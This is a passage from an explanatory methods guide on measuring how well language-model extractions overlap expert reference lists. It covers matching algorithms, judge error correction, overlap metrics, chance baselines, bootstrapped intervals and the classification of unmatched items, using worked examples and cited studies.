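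After judging the pairs, the evaluator decides how many matches to allow per item. *One-to-one* matching uses each item at most once, while *many-to-one* matching lets several items in one list match the same item in the other. Suppose the model lists the skipped inspections as four items, one for each month, and A lists them as one. One-to-one matching leaves three of the model's items unmatched and lowers its precision, although A's finding covers all four. Allowing several matches fixes this, but it also lets one vague model item, such as "The operator neglected safety", match half of A's list. Hossain and Karmaker allow multiple matches in both directions as long as each pair qualifies by itself, so excluding vague items depends entirely on the judge.

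One-to-one matching creates another problem when an item has two possible partners. The numbers below are invented similarity scores between three of A's items (rows) and three of the model's (columns).

| | Model 1: The operator knew about the crack for weeks and did nothing | Model 2: There was no speed limit over the crack | Model 3: The emergency response was slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A1:** The operator knew about the crack but set no speed limit | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
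| **A2:** The operator had known about the crack since March | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| **A3:** Ambulances arrived late | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

A *greedy* method takes the highest score first. It pairs A1 with Model 1 (0.90), then A3 with Model 3 (0.70), which leaves A2 with Model 2 (0.20). The total is 1.80, and a threshold of 0.6 gives two matches. Pairing A1 with Model 2 and A2 with Model 1 instead gives a total of 2.35 and three matches. If these are three of the six matches between A's list and the model's, the greedy method would lower the model's coverage from 60% to 50% only because of how it paired the items.

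With three items, one can try all six pairings, but 10 items allow more than 3.6 million. The *Hungarian algorithm* finds the pairing with the highest total without trying them all. It first turns the scores into costs by subtracting each from the highest, 0.90. It then subtracts the lowest cost in each row from the whole row, and the lowest remaining cost in each column from the whole column. This cannot change which pairing is cheapest, because every pairing uses exactly one number from each row and each column. Here the result is:

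| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A1** | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |
| **A2** | 0 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| **A3** | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 |

No entry in the table is negative, so a pairing of all zeros has the lowest possible total. A2 has a zero only with Model 1, which leaves Model 2 for A1 and Model 3 for A3. When the zeros don't allow a complete pairing, the algorithm adjusts the entries further until they do. The evaluator must then discard pairs that score below the threshold, because the algorithm pairs as many items as it can, however dissimilar they are. If a judge's yes-or-no verdicts replace the scores, the table contains only ones and zeros, and the algorithm finds the largest possible number of matches.

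Price and colleagues used this algorithm to evaluate o4-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025, on cold-spray articles. Neither the model nor the human annotators listed the experiments in any fixed order, so pairing records by position would have been meaningless. The researchers scored the similarity of two records by averaging over their fields, using relative difference for numbers and spelling similarity for text. In a random sample of 20 articles that their software had not flagged as risky, the annotators recorded 80 experiments and the model recorded 77. Of these, 69 matched, so coverage was 86% (69 of 80) and precision was 90% (69 of 77).

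Most of the eight unmatched model records seem to come from a single article. It described six experiments, and the model recorded each one twice, once for its strength measurements and once for its hardness. All the values were right, but one-to-one matching left six of the 12 records unmatched. Without those six, precision would have been 69 of 71, or 97%. The penalty is fair if someone needs to know which strength goes with which hardness, but it is badly misleading as a measure of how often the model made things up.

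### Credit for partial matches

Suppose two of the six matches between A's list and the model's are only partial. The model's coverage is 60% if partial matches count in full, 50% if they count as half, and 40% if they don't count. Half credit is an arbitrary choice, and a judge may call a pair partial whether the missing part is a minor detail or the main point.

Vieira-Vieira, Schneider Chernov and colleagues (2026) gave partial matches full credit in *From archive to resource*. Their teams at the drug companies Bayer and Roche used language models to recover details of old animal studies, such as how the animals received the drug and whether they had fasted, from written reports. An LLM judge compared each value with an expert's and labelled it correct, partially correct or incorrect. For example, "Oral" was partially correct when the expert had written "Oral Gavage", which means through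 a tube into the stomach. Both correct and partially correct values counted as true positives.

On 205 Bayer reports with 44 fields each, average coverage and precision were both about 96%. These averages would be the same if every match had been partial. Some matches were surely full, but the averages don't show how many. Whether the rule is too generous depends on how the data will be used. For example, "oral" is specific enough to separate swallowed drugs from injected ones, but not to find studies that gave the drug through a tube.

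Coverage was also higher because Vieira-Vieira and colleagues counted a value as missed only when the model returned nothing, so a wrong value lowered precision but not coverage. If an expert had recorded 100 values and a model got 80 right, got 15 wrong and left five blank, its coverage would be 80 of 85, or 94%, where the usual definition gives 80%. In the Roche reports, coverage for two fields about anaesthetics was 99% and 100%, while precision was only 72% and 73%, partly because the model mistook drugs used to kill the animals for anaesthetics. An evaluator can avoid most of this confusion by reporting the number of full matches, partial matches, wrong values and blanks, so that readers can calculate whichever score they prefer.

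### Checking the judge

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) reports that most evaluations using an LLM judge treat its verdicts as correct or apply informal fixes such as averaging over several prompts. It is better to have people label a sample of the pairs the judge compared and measure how often the judge is wrong. The labelers should not see the judge's verdicts or know which list an item came from. The sample must include pairs the judge rejected, so that the labelers can find matches it missed.

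The evaluator needs to know both how often the judge misses a real match and how often it accepts a false one, because accuracy alone can hide a serious problem. Only six of the 150 pairs in the derailment example match, so a judge that rejected every pair would be right 96% of the time. A judge that found all six but wrongly accepted 3% of the others would be right 97% of the time and would add about four false matches. A random sample of 50 pairs would contain only about two real matches, too few to show how often the judge misses one. It is easier to take A's items one at a time and ask people whether the model's list contains each.

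Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how to correct the final figure with these error rates. The judge's *sensitivity* is the share of real matches that it accepts, and its *specificity* is the share of non-matches that it rejects. Suppose a study has 1,000 reference items, of which the model really found 500, and the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%. It accepts 450 of the 500 real matches and wrongly accepts 150 of the other 500. The study would report a coverage of 60% when the truth is 50%. Working backwards from the reported figure gives

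true coverage = (reported coverage + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

which here is (0.6 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.3 / 0.6, or 50%.

With these rates, the judge overstates coverage when the true figure is below 75% and understates it when the true figure is above 75%. Because this pulls scores toward 75%, a study that compares two models may report too small a difference between them.

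The correction also widens the reported interval. If people labelled 100 real matches and 100 non-matches to estimate the two rates, Lee, Zeng and colleagues' formula would give a 95% confidence interval of about 39% to 60% for the corrected coverage. Narrowing it to five points either way would take about 640 labels, even with unlimited reference items. This uncertainty exists without the correction too, but reporting 60% with no interval hides it.

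*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examines when the correction goes wrong. The correction divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which is 0 for a judge that guesses and 1 for a perfect judge. When this value is 0.1, an error of one percentage point in the estimated specificity can move the corrected coverage by up to 10 points. A better formula won't help much at that level, so the evaluator needs a better judge.

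An evaluator can also go wrong by borrowing error rates from a different comparison. Fiedler had a judge grade two models' answers to biology questions, and the denominator of the error correction was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for the other's. Applying one model's error rates to both produced a confident conclusion that the better model was worse. The same could happen when an evaluator compares model-expert overlap with the overlap between two experts. Matching may well be easier for the judge when both lists come from experts who use the same professional vocabulary, so each comparison needs its own labelled sample.

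All of this assumes that the people who label the sample are right. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that if they are not, the measured error rates describe how well the judge agrees with the labelers rather than with the truth. Known human error rates can be corrected for in much the same way, but only if the people and the judge make mistakes independently. That is doubtful for matching, where both are likely to get the same pairs wrong. In 23% of the 300 model errors that Hossain and Karmaker examined, the two texts expressed related information in substantially different words, and a tired annotator could easily miss the connection too.

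## Turning matches into an overlap percentage

After matching the two lists, an evaluator has three counts: items in the extraction (*m*), items in the reference (*r*) and matches, or shared items (*s*). For the model and expert A, these are 15, 10 and 6. Researchers combine the three counts in at least six ways.

| Measure | Formula | Model against A | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | *s* / *r* | 6/10 = 60% | How much of A's list does the model have? |
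| Precision | *s* / *m* | 6/15 = 40% | How much of the model's list does A have? |
| F1 | 2 × precision × coverage / (precision + coverage) | 0.48/1.00 = 48% | Are coverage and precision both high? |
| Dice | 2*s* / (*m* + *r*) | 12/25 = 48% | How many of the entries in the two lists have a match? |
| Jaccard | *s* / (*m* + *r* − *s*) | 6/19 = 32% | How many of the different items are in both lists? |
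| Szymkiewicz–Simpson overlap coefficient | *s* / the smaller of *m* and *r* | 6/10 = 60% | How much of the shorter list is in the longer one? |

An "overlap" reported in a paper could be any of these. In *Can large language models provide useful feedback on research papers?*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compared GPT-4's criticisms of papers with those of human reviewers. Their main overlap figure is the share of GPT-4's comments that a reviewer also made, which is precision in the terms used here. They also checked their conclusions with Jaccard, Dice and the overlap coefficient.

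F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and coverage, and it stays close to the smaller of the two. If a model copied out the whole inquiry report as 500 items and so matched all 10 of A's, its coverage would be 100% and its precision 2%. The ordinary average of those would be 51%, but F1 would be 4%.

F1 and Dice are the same measure. Precision is *s*/*m* and coverage is *s*/*r*, so

F1 = 2 / (1/precision + 1/coverage) = 2 / (*m*/*s* + *r*/*s*) = 2*s* / (*m* + *r*)

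The two names come from different fields, F1 from document search and Dice from ecology. *Accuracy Measures for the Comparison of Classifiers* (2012) lists a third, Hellden's mean accuracy index. Jaccard follows from F1 alone. Dividing the top and bottom of its formula by *m* + *r* gives

Jaccard = (F1/2) / (1 − F1/2) = F1 / (2 − F1)

which here is 0.48/1.52, or 0.32. A Jaccard of 32% is therefore no worse a result than an F1 of 48%. Hand, Christen and Kirielle (2020), in *An Interpretable Transformation of the F-measure*, point out that the two always rank systems in the same order. They offer Jaccard as the easier one to interpret, because an average of precision and coverage "has no interpretation as a probability". For two lists, though, F1 does have one. It is the chance that an entry drawn at random from all 25 has a match in the other list.

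These identities assume one-to-one matching. If an evaluator lets four of the model's items match one of A's items, precision counts four matches and coverage counts only one, so F1 no longer equals Dice.

The overlap coefficient needs the most care because it equals coverage when the reference is the shorter list and precision when the extraction is, so its meaning can change from one document to the next within a study. A model that lists a single finding scores 100% if the reference also contains it. *When Stability Fails* (2026) used the coefficient to compare genes selected by LLMs with those selected by a standard statistical program, because the lists differed in size. The paper also reports Jaccard, which showed the same trends and would have been low if a high overlap coefficient had come only from one list being very short.

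### The effect of list length

Coverage and precision differ only because the lists differ in length:

coverage = precision × *m* / *r*

For the model and A, this is 40% × 15/10 = 60%. A model can raise its coverage by listing more items, as long as some of the new ones match. If an evaluator randomly cut the model's list to 10 items, the length of A's, four of the six matches would remain on average, and coverage would fall to 40%.

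With one-to-one matching, coverage cannot exceed *m*/*r* and precision cannot exceed *r*/*m*. The model listed 15 items and A listed 10, so the model's precision against A could not have exceeded 67%, even if its list had included everything A found and five more true findings.

A length limit held scores down in *Structural Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Boudourides, 2026), where gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, had to reconstruct 30 entries from the 1911 edition of Roget's *Thesaurus*. The model received only the name of each entry, so this tested memory rather than extraction, but the scoring works the same way. The prompt limited each list of nouns, verbs, adjectives or adverbs to 10–20 terms, while entries averaged 92 terms in total. Even a perfect answer could have covered only 40% of the nouns, 54% of the verbs and adverbs, and 59% of the adjectives.

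Actual coverage was between 6% and 11%, and F1 was between 0.07 and 0.15. The limit explains only part of these low scores. The model wrote 375 nouns and the reference had 1,198, so the model could have covered at most 31% of the reference's nouns, but it covered 10%. The limit does not lower precision, yet at best only about one in three generated terms appeared in the 1911 entry.

Boudourides accepted only exact matches, which rejected any synonym that Roget didn't list. The model also produced none of the 262 words that the 1911 edition marked as obsolete. For "Dextrality", by which Roget meant right-handedness, the model listed words for skill, such as "adroitness", and matched nothing. F1 for nouns also fell from 0.15 to 0.02 when Boudourides compared whole segments between semicolons instead of single terms.

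Very long lists have the opposite problem. *Beyond Precision* (Jafari, Allan and Iyyer, 2026) compared six models' long answers with facts taken from retrieved documents. On questions from the LongFact collection, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made about eight claims for every fact in the reference. It had the highest coverage, at 44.4%, but the documents supported only 28.6% of its claims, the lowest share of any model. GPT-4o-mini covered 42.6% with about five claims per fact, and the documents supported 38.6% of them. What the paper calls precision is closer to source support, so adding claims does not automatically lower it. Gemini scored lower because its extra claims more often went beyond the evidence. The other models showed no such trade-off between coverage and support.

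One remedy is to compare lists of equal length. When Liang and colleagues measured agreement between two human reviewers, they limited the first reviewer's comments to the number GPT-4 had made on the same paper. They kept the earliest comments rather than a random selection, which may have favoured the humans slightly because reviewers often start with their main points. In *Nature*-family reviews, 21% of comments in the first quarter of a review matched GPT-4's, compared with 17% in the second quarter. The results were similar without the limit, so the choice probably made little difference in that study.

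### Matches by chance

Even two lists drawn blindly from the same report would have some items in common. Suppose the report contains *N* possible findings and the model picks its 15 at random. Each of A's 10 findings then has a 15/*N* chance of being among them, so

expected matches = *m* × *r* / *N*

If *N* is 30, the expected number of matches is 5, one fewer than the model had, and a random list would get at least six matches 35% of the time. If *N* is 100, the expected number is 1.5, and a random list would get at least six only about once in 1,600 tries.

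But nobody knows *N* for an open list. The three lists in the example contain 22 different items, and setting *N* to 22 would give 6.8 expected matches, more than the model had. An inquiry's report surely contains many more than 22 statements, but most are not serious candidates for a list. Nearly every reader would list the cause of the derailment, for example, while hardly anyone would list the dates of the hearings. It therefore makes sense to try several values of *N* and see whether the conclusion changes.

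*Jaccard/Tanimoto similarity test and estimation methods for biological presence-absence data* (Chung, Miasojedow and colleagues, 2019) derives the expected value of Jaccard and subtracts it from the observed value, to test whether two species occur in the same places more often than chance would predict. For the model and A, the expected Jaccard is 0.25 if *N* is 30 and 0.06 if *N* is 100, so the observed 0.32 is slightly above chance in the first case and far above it in the second. *Probabilistic, statistical and algorithmic aspects of the similarity of texts* (2015) makes a similar calculation to judge how much the Gospels have in common.

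A *shuffled control* tests for another kind of chance match, and does not require *N*. It compares the extraction from one document with the reference for a different document. Some findings, such as "Staff training was inadequate", would fit almost any accident report, so a model could list them without reading the report. If the model's findings about this derailment also matched four of the 10 findings an expert had listed for a different derailment, much of the model's 60% coverage might come from generic findings.

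The shuffled comparison should use a similar document. Liang and colleagues paired GPT-4's comments on each journal paper with human comments on another paper from the same journal and broad field, and the overlap almost vanished. Boudourides compared each entry the model wrote with the other 29 reference entries, and the average Jaccard fell from 0.081 to 0.0005. The model's terms were specific to the entry, even though few of them matched. This test was easy to pass because entries such as "Brown" and "Permission" share few words anyway. Two derailments are harder to tell apart because both may have involved a cracked rail. Subtracting the shuffled score would then penalise the model for a correct finding.

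A shuffled control also cannot detect a model that picks statements at random from the right report, because those statements would all concern this derailment and few would match another report's findings. To check for this, an evaluator could draw 15 statements at random from the report and match them against A's list in the usual way. This would give a chance baseline without requiring a guess at *N*.

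### When one item matters more than the others

All six formulas count every item equally. Suppose one of the four items that the model missed in A's list is the cause of the derailment. Its coverage is 60%, exactly as it would be if it had found the cause and missed a remark about station signs. A common remedy is to give each reference item a weight:

weighted coverage = total weight of the matched reference items / total weight of all reference items

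If the cause has a weight of 5 and A's other nine items each have a weight of 1, a model that finds the cause and five others scores 10/14, or 71%. A model that finds six items but misses the cause scores 6/14, or 43%.

Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025), in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, tested how well plain coverage detects such an omission. In their example, a question asks how many planets are in the solar system, and an answer that names them all without saying that there are eight scores nearly as well as a complete one. For each of 6,733 queries, they had GPT-4o write an answer and then delete the most important piece of information from it. GPT-4o also listed facts from source documents for each query and labelled each fact as vital or good to have.

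For questions with a single answer, the deletion lowered coverage of all facts from 27.7% to 19.1% and coverage of vital facts from 52.4% to 27.5%, so counting only vital facts makes the score more sensitive to the deletion. It helps much less with open-ended requests such as "Tell me about George Washington", which are more like asking for an inquiry's findings. For these, coverage fell from 24.4% to 18.6% for all facts and from 40.9% to 29.9% for vital ones, relative losses of 24% and 27%. GPT-4o had labelled about 10 facts per open-ended request as vital, compared with three per single-answer question, so losing one made less difference. Wanner and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has established which facts matter most in a biography, and they leave open where weights should come from.

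Experts can set the weights themselves, preferably before they see any extraction. The weights can also depend on how many people mention an item, as Nenkova and Passonneau did with summaries. If A's items count double when expert B listed them too, the model's coverage rises from 60% to 67%, because its extraction includes four of the five items that A and B share. *MAD-Fact* (2025) replaces the people with several language models and gives more weight to facts that appear in more of their answers. This costs little, but it gives a model a higher score for including the same facts as other models.

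Jafari and colleagues had a language model rate the importance of each fact directly. They used 583 prompts, of which 183 asked for biographies, 200 came from LongFact and 200 came from LongForm. For each prompt, they retrieved documents, had a model extract short facts from them and merged the duplicates. A judge model then rated every fact from 1 to 5 on *relevance*, or how directly it helps to answer the prompt, and on *salience*, or how central it is to the topic. To get a fact's weight, they rescaled each rating to run from 0 to 1 and added the two, with optional multipliers to favour one or the other. A fact rated 5 on both has a weight of 2, one rated 3 and 2 has a weight of 0.75, and one rated 1 on both has a weight of 0, so missing it doesn't lower the score.

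The six models, all from 2024 or 2025, answered without seeing the documents, so the results measure what they remembered rather than what they could extract. With all facts counted equally, they covered 3% to 11% of the facts for biographies, 30% to 44% for LongFact and 4% to 9% for LongForm. Jafari and colleagues then ranked the facts by importance and measured coverage of the top fact, the top five and the whole list. The models covered the few most important facts better than the full set. They often did worse on the top fact when facts were ranked by relevance alone, which suggests that they tend to mention the most prominent fact even if another answers the question more directly.

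Jafari and colleagues also conclude that models generally do much better on precision than on coverage, but on LongFact three of the six models had higher coverage than precision. In the biographies, the documents supported at most 14% of any model's claims, which seems too low to be explained by model errors alone. The retrieved evidence was probably too thin, and Jafari and colleagues warn that missing evidence can distort the scores. A language model judge may also rate importance the way the tested models do, which would make their weighted coverage look better than it would to an expert.

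### Combining several documents

Suppose expert A also lists 40 findings from a second, much longer report, and the model finds eight of them. Its coverage is 60% on the first report and 20% on the second. Averaging the two percentages gives 40%, while pooling the items gives 14 of 50, or 28%. Papers often call the average a *macro* score and the pooled figure a *micro* score.

The pooled figure is the share of all the expert's items that the model found, which means that long documents dominate it. In the Roget study, which uses a pooled figure, one entry had more than 250 terms and cross-references, nearly three times the average. *RDMA* (2025), which looks for rare diseases in patients' health records, also uses a pooled figure. *LongRecall* (2025) and Jafari and colleagues instead average the percentages for each document. An average is a better guide to how a model will do on the next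 document, but it gives a report with two findings the same weight as one with 40. When the average is 40% and the pooled figure is only 28%, both are worth reporting, because the model is evidently doing worse on long documents.

Averaging can also produce results that look like mistakes. In Jafari and colleagues' biography test, Llama-3.1-8B had a precision of 8.0%, a coverage of 5.0% and an F1 of 4.0%, which is lower than either. F1 can't be lower than both precision and coverage for a single document, but it can be when researchers calculate F1 for each document and then average the scores. If a model has 100% precision and 20% coverage on one document and the reverse on another, precision and coverage both average 60%, but F1 averages 33%.

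F1 and Jaccard can rank two models differently when scores are averaged across documents. Suppose one model has an F1 of 100% on one document and 0% on another, and a second model has 60% on both. The second model has the higher average F1, 60% against 50%. But an F1 of 60% is a Jaccard of 43%, while scores of 100% and 0% are the same on both measures, so the first model has the higher average Jaccard, 50% against 43%. The two measures are guaranteed to rank models the same way only on a single document or on counts pooled across documents.

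### How much the score depends on the documents

A model that covers 60% of the reference items in one set of 30 documents might cover 50% or 70% in another. Evaluators often estimate this variation with a *bootstrap*, which repeatedly draws new samples from the documents they already have. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), which measures how many deliberately inserted errors AI reviewers find in research papers, does it as follows:

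1. Draw papers at random from the sample, putting each one back before the next draw, until there are as many as in the original sample. Some papers will appear two or three times and others not at all.
2. Recalculate the pooled coverage for the papers drawn.
3. Repeat this 5,000 times.
4. Sort the results and report the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the 95% interval.

With the two inquiry reports above, only three results are possible: 60% if both draws give the first report, 20% if both give the second, and 28% if each comes up once. The interval would run from 20% to 60%.

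The bootstrap has to draw whole documents because items within a document are not independent. A reviewer that catches one inserted error in a paper is more likely to catch the others, which share the paper's subject and style. Likewise, if faulty software garbled a report's text, that one fault might make the model miss 10 findings. At the extremes, according to *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), a group whose items all succeed or fail together counts as one observation, and unrelated items each count separately.

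Most data lie in between. *Does Document Structure Help Dense Retrieval?* (2026), a study of document search with several queries per document, estimates that resampling single queries would treat the sample as about three times larger than it was, making the intervals roughly 40% too narrow. In *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), which compares research proposals written by language models, resampling whole groups of comparisons instead of single ones widened the intervals by 11% to 27%, but the models' ranking stayed the same in all 10,000 resamples.

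Tests on a few dozen documents leave a lot of uncertainty. In Boudourides's study, F1 for adverbs was 0.07 on 30 thesaurus entries, with an interval from 0.03 to 0.14. When the model supplied publication dates for 50 papers, F1 was 0.30, with an interval from 0.18 to 0.42. For the birth dates of 1,527 philosophers, the interval was only 0.19 to 0.24. The width shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of documents, so halving it takes about four times as many. Studies that need expert annotation often use fifty documents, as the tax-court study *From Judgments to Issues* does.

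With very few documents, even these intervals can be too narrow, because the bootstrap can only resample the documents it has. If coverage were 60% on each of five documents, every resample would give 60% and the interval would have no width. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against the standard formula for intervals when there are fewer than a few hundred data points, and considers a Bayesian alternative that models the groups directly. None of these methods accounts for the choice of expert. If A's lists are unusually short, they may raise or lower the score on every document, and resampling the documents won't reveal that effect.

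Comparing two models takes fewer documents if both work on the same ones. The evaluator calculates the difference between their scores on each document and resamples those differences, much as *Does Document Structure Help Dense Retrieval?* does with its queries. Some documents are hard for every model, and that variation largely cancels out in the difference, so two models may differ clearly even if their separate intervals overlap widely.

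## What the unmatched items turn out to be

The model's precision against expert A is 40%, but it invented only one of the nine items that are not on A's list. Its *source support*, the share of its items that the source supports, is therefore 14 of 15, or 93%.

Someone has to look at the unmatched items in both A's list and the model's to find out what they are. The table gives an invented example of each kind.

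| Whose item | What it is | The item | What the inquiry's report says |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's | Invention | A passenger pulled the emergency brake. | Nothing about a brake |
| Model's | Distortion | The signaller had known about the crack since March. | The operator had known since March |
| Model's | True but trivial | The inquiry sat for 19 days. | The same |
| Model's | True and important | Rail from the same faulty batch is still in use elsewhere. | The same |
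| A's | Real omission by the model | The emergency radio did not work. | The same |
| A's | Difference of focus | The guard had worked nine days without a break. | The same, in an appendix on staffing |
| A's | Outside knowledge | The operator had a similar derailment in 2019. | Nothing about earlier derailments |
| A's | Expert error | The driver broke the speed limit over the crack. | There was no speed limit over the crack |
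| One in each list | Missed match | Model: Medical help took an hour to arrive. A: Ambulances arrived late. | Ambulances took an hour |

Missed matches are worth looking for first, because each one leaves an unmatched item in both lists, which lowers both scores. If the judge had overlooked one match between the model and A, the true count would be seven. Precision would rise from 40% to 47% and coverage from 60% to 70%.

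Coverage also counts against the model any of A's items that were not in the report. Suppose that, of the four items the model missed, A remembered one from an earlier accident and got another by misreading a page. Only eight of A's ten items were then in the report, and the model found six of those, or 75%. The model should not reproduce the misreading. The remembered item is a harder case, because a client who asked for an expert's analysis might value it more than anything in the report, while a client who asked for a list of the report's findings would have to delete it.

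### What models add

The most detailed count of unmatched content comes from *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal*, the August 2026 study of papers on a virus and breast cancer. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and their cheaper versions, GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash, answered the same questions as the experts. The free-text questions covered topics such as each paper's limitations and the most important features of its method. The team kept the 75 cases in which all three of a paper's experts had given a usable answer to the same question. For each case, it combined the three expert answers into one reference, compared each model's answer with that reference by hand, and checked anything extra against the paper.

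| Model | Answers that omitted something | Answers with additions the paper supports | Answers with inventions or distortions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68 | 51 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64 | 62 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 67 | 62 | 0 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 66 | 62 | 7 |

In 62 of its 75 answers, GPT-5 included something that none of the three experts had mentioned, and the paper supported the addition every time. A precision score would have counted all of these additions as errors.

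These are counts of answers, not items, so they don't give a figure for source support. An answer with one true addition counts the same as an answer with ten. The last two columns add up to the number of answers with any additions, so an answer with both true and false additions apparently went into only one column, presumably the last.

Most of the false content was distorted rather than made up. Gemini 2.5 Flash misrepresented a quality-control step in a laboratory test and, in another answer, left some tissue samples out of a total. GPT-5 Nano gave seven faulty answers but made only four separate errors, because it repeated some of them under a second question. For example, it misread a table and confused the spread of a cancer with how common the cancer was. It also wrongly described a study as lacking proper controls and called this a critical flaw.

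The larger models did give some false items when asked for contradictions within the paper. A single human evaluator had found 13 across the whole set. GPT-5 found one of these, five real ones that the evaluator had missed, and two that were not contradictions. If each of these counts as one item, its precision against the evaluator was one in eight, while its source support was six in eight. Gemini 2.5 Pro found none of the 13, but it found three real contradictions that the evaluator had missed and one false one. In the false one, it claimed that some subgroup figures did not add up, then showed in the same answer that they did. Its precision was zero and its source support was 75%.

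True additions varied a lot in value. When asked about methods, the models often just gave more detail than the experts, such as exactly which controls a study had used. When asked about limitations, they tended to raise much the same set for every paper, with small changes to fit each one. One was that preserved tissue loses genetic material over time, which can hide a virus. This is a fair point about any study that uses such tissue, but an expert might leave it out because every reader in the field knows it. The team also saw models raise pivotal limitations that all three experts had missed, but it did not count these cases, so it is unclear whether most of the 62 were padding or insight.

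The model adds some items because it and the human annotators follow different rules about what to include. *Evaluation of large language model (LLM)-based clinical abstraction*, a study by the health-technology company Tempus, compared a model with two people extracting data from lung-cancer records. Where neither person had entered a value, the model entered one 4.9% of the time for most kinds of data, but 38.5% of the time for biomarkers, the tumour characteristics that guide treatment. Most of the biomarker discrepancy arose because the model included results from Tempus's own tests, while the human abstractors recorded only results from other laboratories. An added instruction about which laboratories' results to include might have removed much of it.

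### Why models overlap more with each other

The Witwatersrand team had also used GPT-5 to judge overlap in the 75 sets of answers, with two scores from 0 to 4. The *pairwise overlap score* compares two answers, and a 4 means they make all the same points with the same nuances. The *combined overlap score* compares a model's answer with all three experts' answers together. A 4 requires the model's answer to be comprehensive, succinct and "as good as, or better than" the experts' answers.

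Adding a model to a group of three experts made no statistically significant difference to the pairwise scores. The models' combined scores were higher than their pairwise scores, and mostly 2 or above. The team concludes that the models resembled the experts about as much as the experts resembled one another, and that the models' output combined points from several experts rather than matching just one.

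Both conclusions are plausible, but the scores are weaker evidence for them than they appear to be. Three experts and a model make six pairs, three of which contain only experts. Averaging over all six therefore halves any gap between the model and the experts, which makes it harder to detect. Comparing the two scores is also unreliable because they measure different things. A true point that the other answer lacks lowers the pairwise score, but it lowers the combined score only if the judge finds it irrelevant or wordy. A long, accurate answer could score better on the combined scale even if it drew on no more than one expert's points.

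In free-text answers, the models overlapped far more with each other than the experts did. On multiple-choice questions and rating scales, the models agreed with one another about as much as the experts did. The team thinks the most likely reason is that the models wrote longer answers, typically listing several observations where an expert gave one or two. Similar training data may also contribute. A shared developer can't be the whole explanation, since Gemini 2.5 Flash overlapped more with GPT-5 than GPT-5 did with GPT-5 Nano.

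The gap between models and experts may be even larger than the scores indicate. The team scored a few pairs by hand to check the judge, which had scored five of the six expert pairs higher than the human did, two of them by two points. Six pairs are far too few to establish a bias, but they are a reason not to rely heavily on the exact scores.

If a second model were used to decide which of the first model's additions to keep, its agreement would be weak evidence that an addition was important, because the models in this study tended to add and omit the same things. A second model might be more useful for catching inventions, since none of Gemini 2.5 Flash's errors coincided with any of GPT-5 Nano's. But the two models made only six distinct errors between them, so the lack of overlap could easily be luck.

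### What models leave out

Each model omitted something in the reference from 64 to 68 of its 75 answers. These counts overstate the problem because the reference combined three experts who had often concentrated on different aspects of a paper, so nearly any single answer would lack something that one of them had said. One expert's answer would probably have done no better against the other two, but the team did not run that comparison.

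Most of the omissions were minor or reflected a difference of focus. The more serious ones concerned methods. The models often left out the country of the study or any comment on the sample size, and they were less likely than the experts to point out possible errors or missing information. Some apparent omissions arose because an expert had described a study's results when asked about its methods.

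The two omissions the team considered most severe are also the hardest to classify. In each, all three experts counted a paper as support for one of the criteria for showing that a microbe causes cancer, while a model (GPT-5 in one case, GPT-5 Nano in the other) classified it as not supporting that criterion. The team found both models' reasoning valid and stricter about the criterion's definition than the experts' had been, so these omissions could equally be counted as expert errors.

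In other studies, most errors are omissions. In *What level of automation is “good enough”?*, Li, Mathrani and Susnjak (2026) had three models from 2024 and 2025 extract data from 58 clinical trials pooled in six earlier meta-analyses. With general instructions, the models extracted statistical results with 86% to 94% precision but only 21% to 45% coverage. Across all tests, 87.8% of about 22,000 errors were missing values, 10.3% were wrong values, and the rest were wrong units or overly vague answers.

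The models missed many of those values because the general instructions did not name the measurements in the reference, which contained only those that the meta-analyses had used. When Li and colleagues told the models which outcomes to look for, such as bone density at the hip, Gemini 2.0 Flash's coverage of statistical results rose from 44.5% to 76.0%, closing more than half of the gap to full coverage. Its precision also rose slightly. GPT-4o-mini, the weakest of the three, only went from 21.4% to 38.1%, so it probably could not find many of the remaining values. Asking the models to review and correct their first attempt added an average of only 1.8 percentage points.

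Wrong values sometimes outnumber missing ones. In *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR* (health economics and outcomes research), an average of 13.4% of extractions were incorrect, 7.9% were missing and 5.3% were incomplete. Costs were incorrect most often, at 25.4%. A study may report costs per patient, per year or per treatment, and in several currencies, so a model may find the relevant table but take the wrong figure from it.

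Evaluators can trace some real omissions to a cause. In *Large Language Model Versus Manual Review for Clinical Data Curation*, details of surgery were missing from 12.2% of the model's extractions from breast-cancer records and from 3.1% of the manual ones. The problem arose with patients who had undergone several operations, because the model usually took its data from one operation, while human reviewers combined details from all of them. Knowing this, a hospital can check those patients' records by hand.

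Koevorden and colleagues sorted mismatches this way when they evaluated a model that extracted data from 1,482 pages of notes on 60 head-and-neck cancer patients. Two physicians extracted the same 29 categories of data and agreed on a consensus. Six clinical experts then judged 2,555 values in two steps. They first decided, without knowing which version came from the model, whether the model's value matched the consensus. They then labeled each mismatch as incorrect, incomplete, missing, hallucinated or "overcomplete", meaning that the model had given more than the consensus did. This order is sensible because someone already looking for hallucinations may be quicker to call a pair a mismatch.

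Accuracy ranged from 74% for pathology to 90% for patient characteristics. Hallucinations made up 0.16% of the values, or about four, and the experts considered their impact low. They rated 68 other values as high-impact errors, meaning errors that could have seriously affected a patient. An evaluation that checked only for hallucinations would have missed all of these errors and passed the model.

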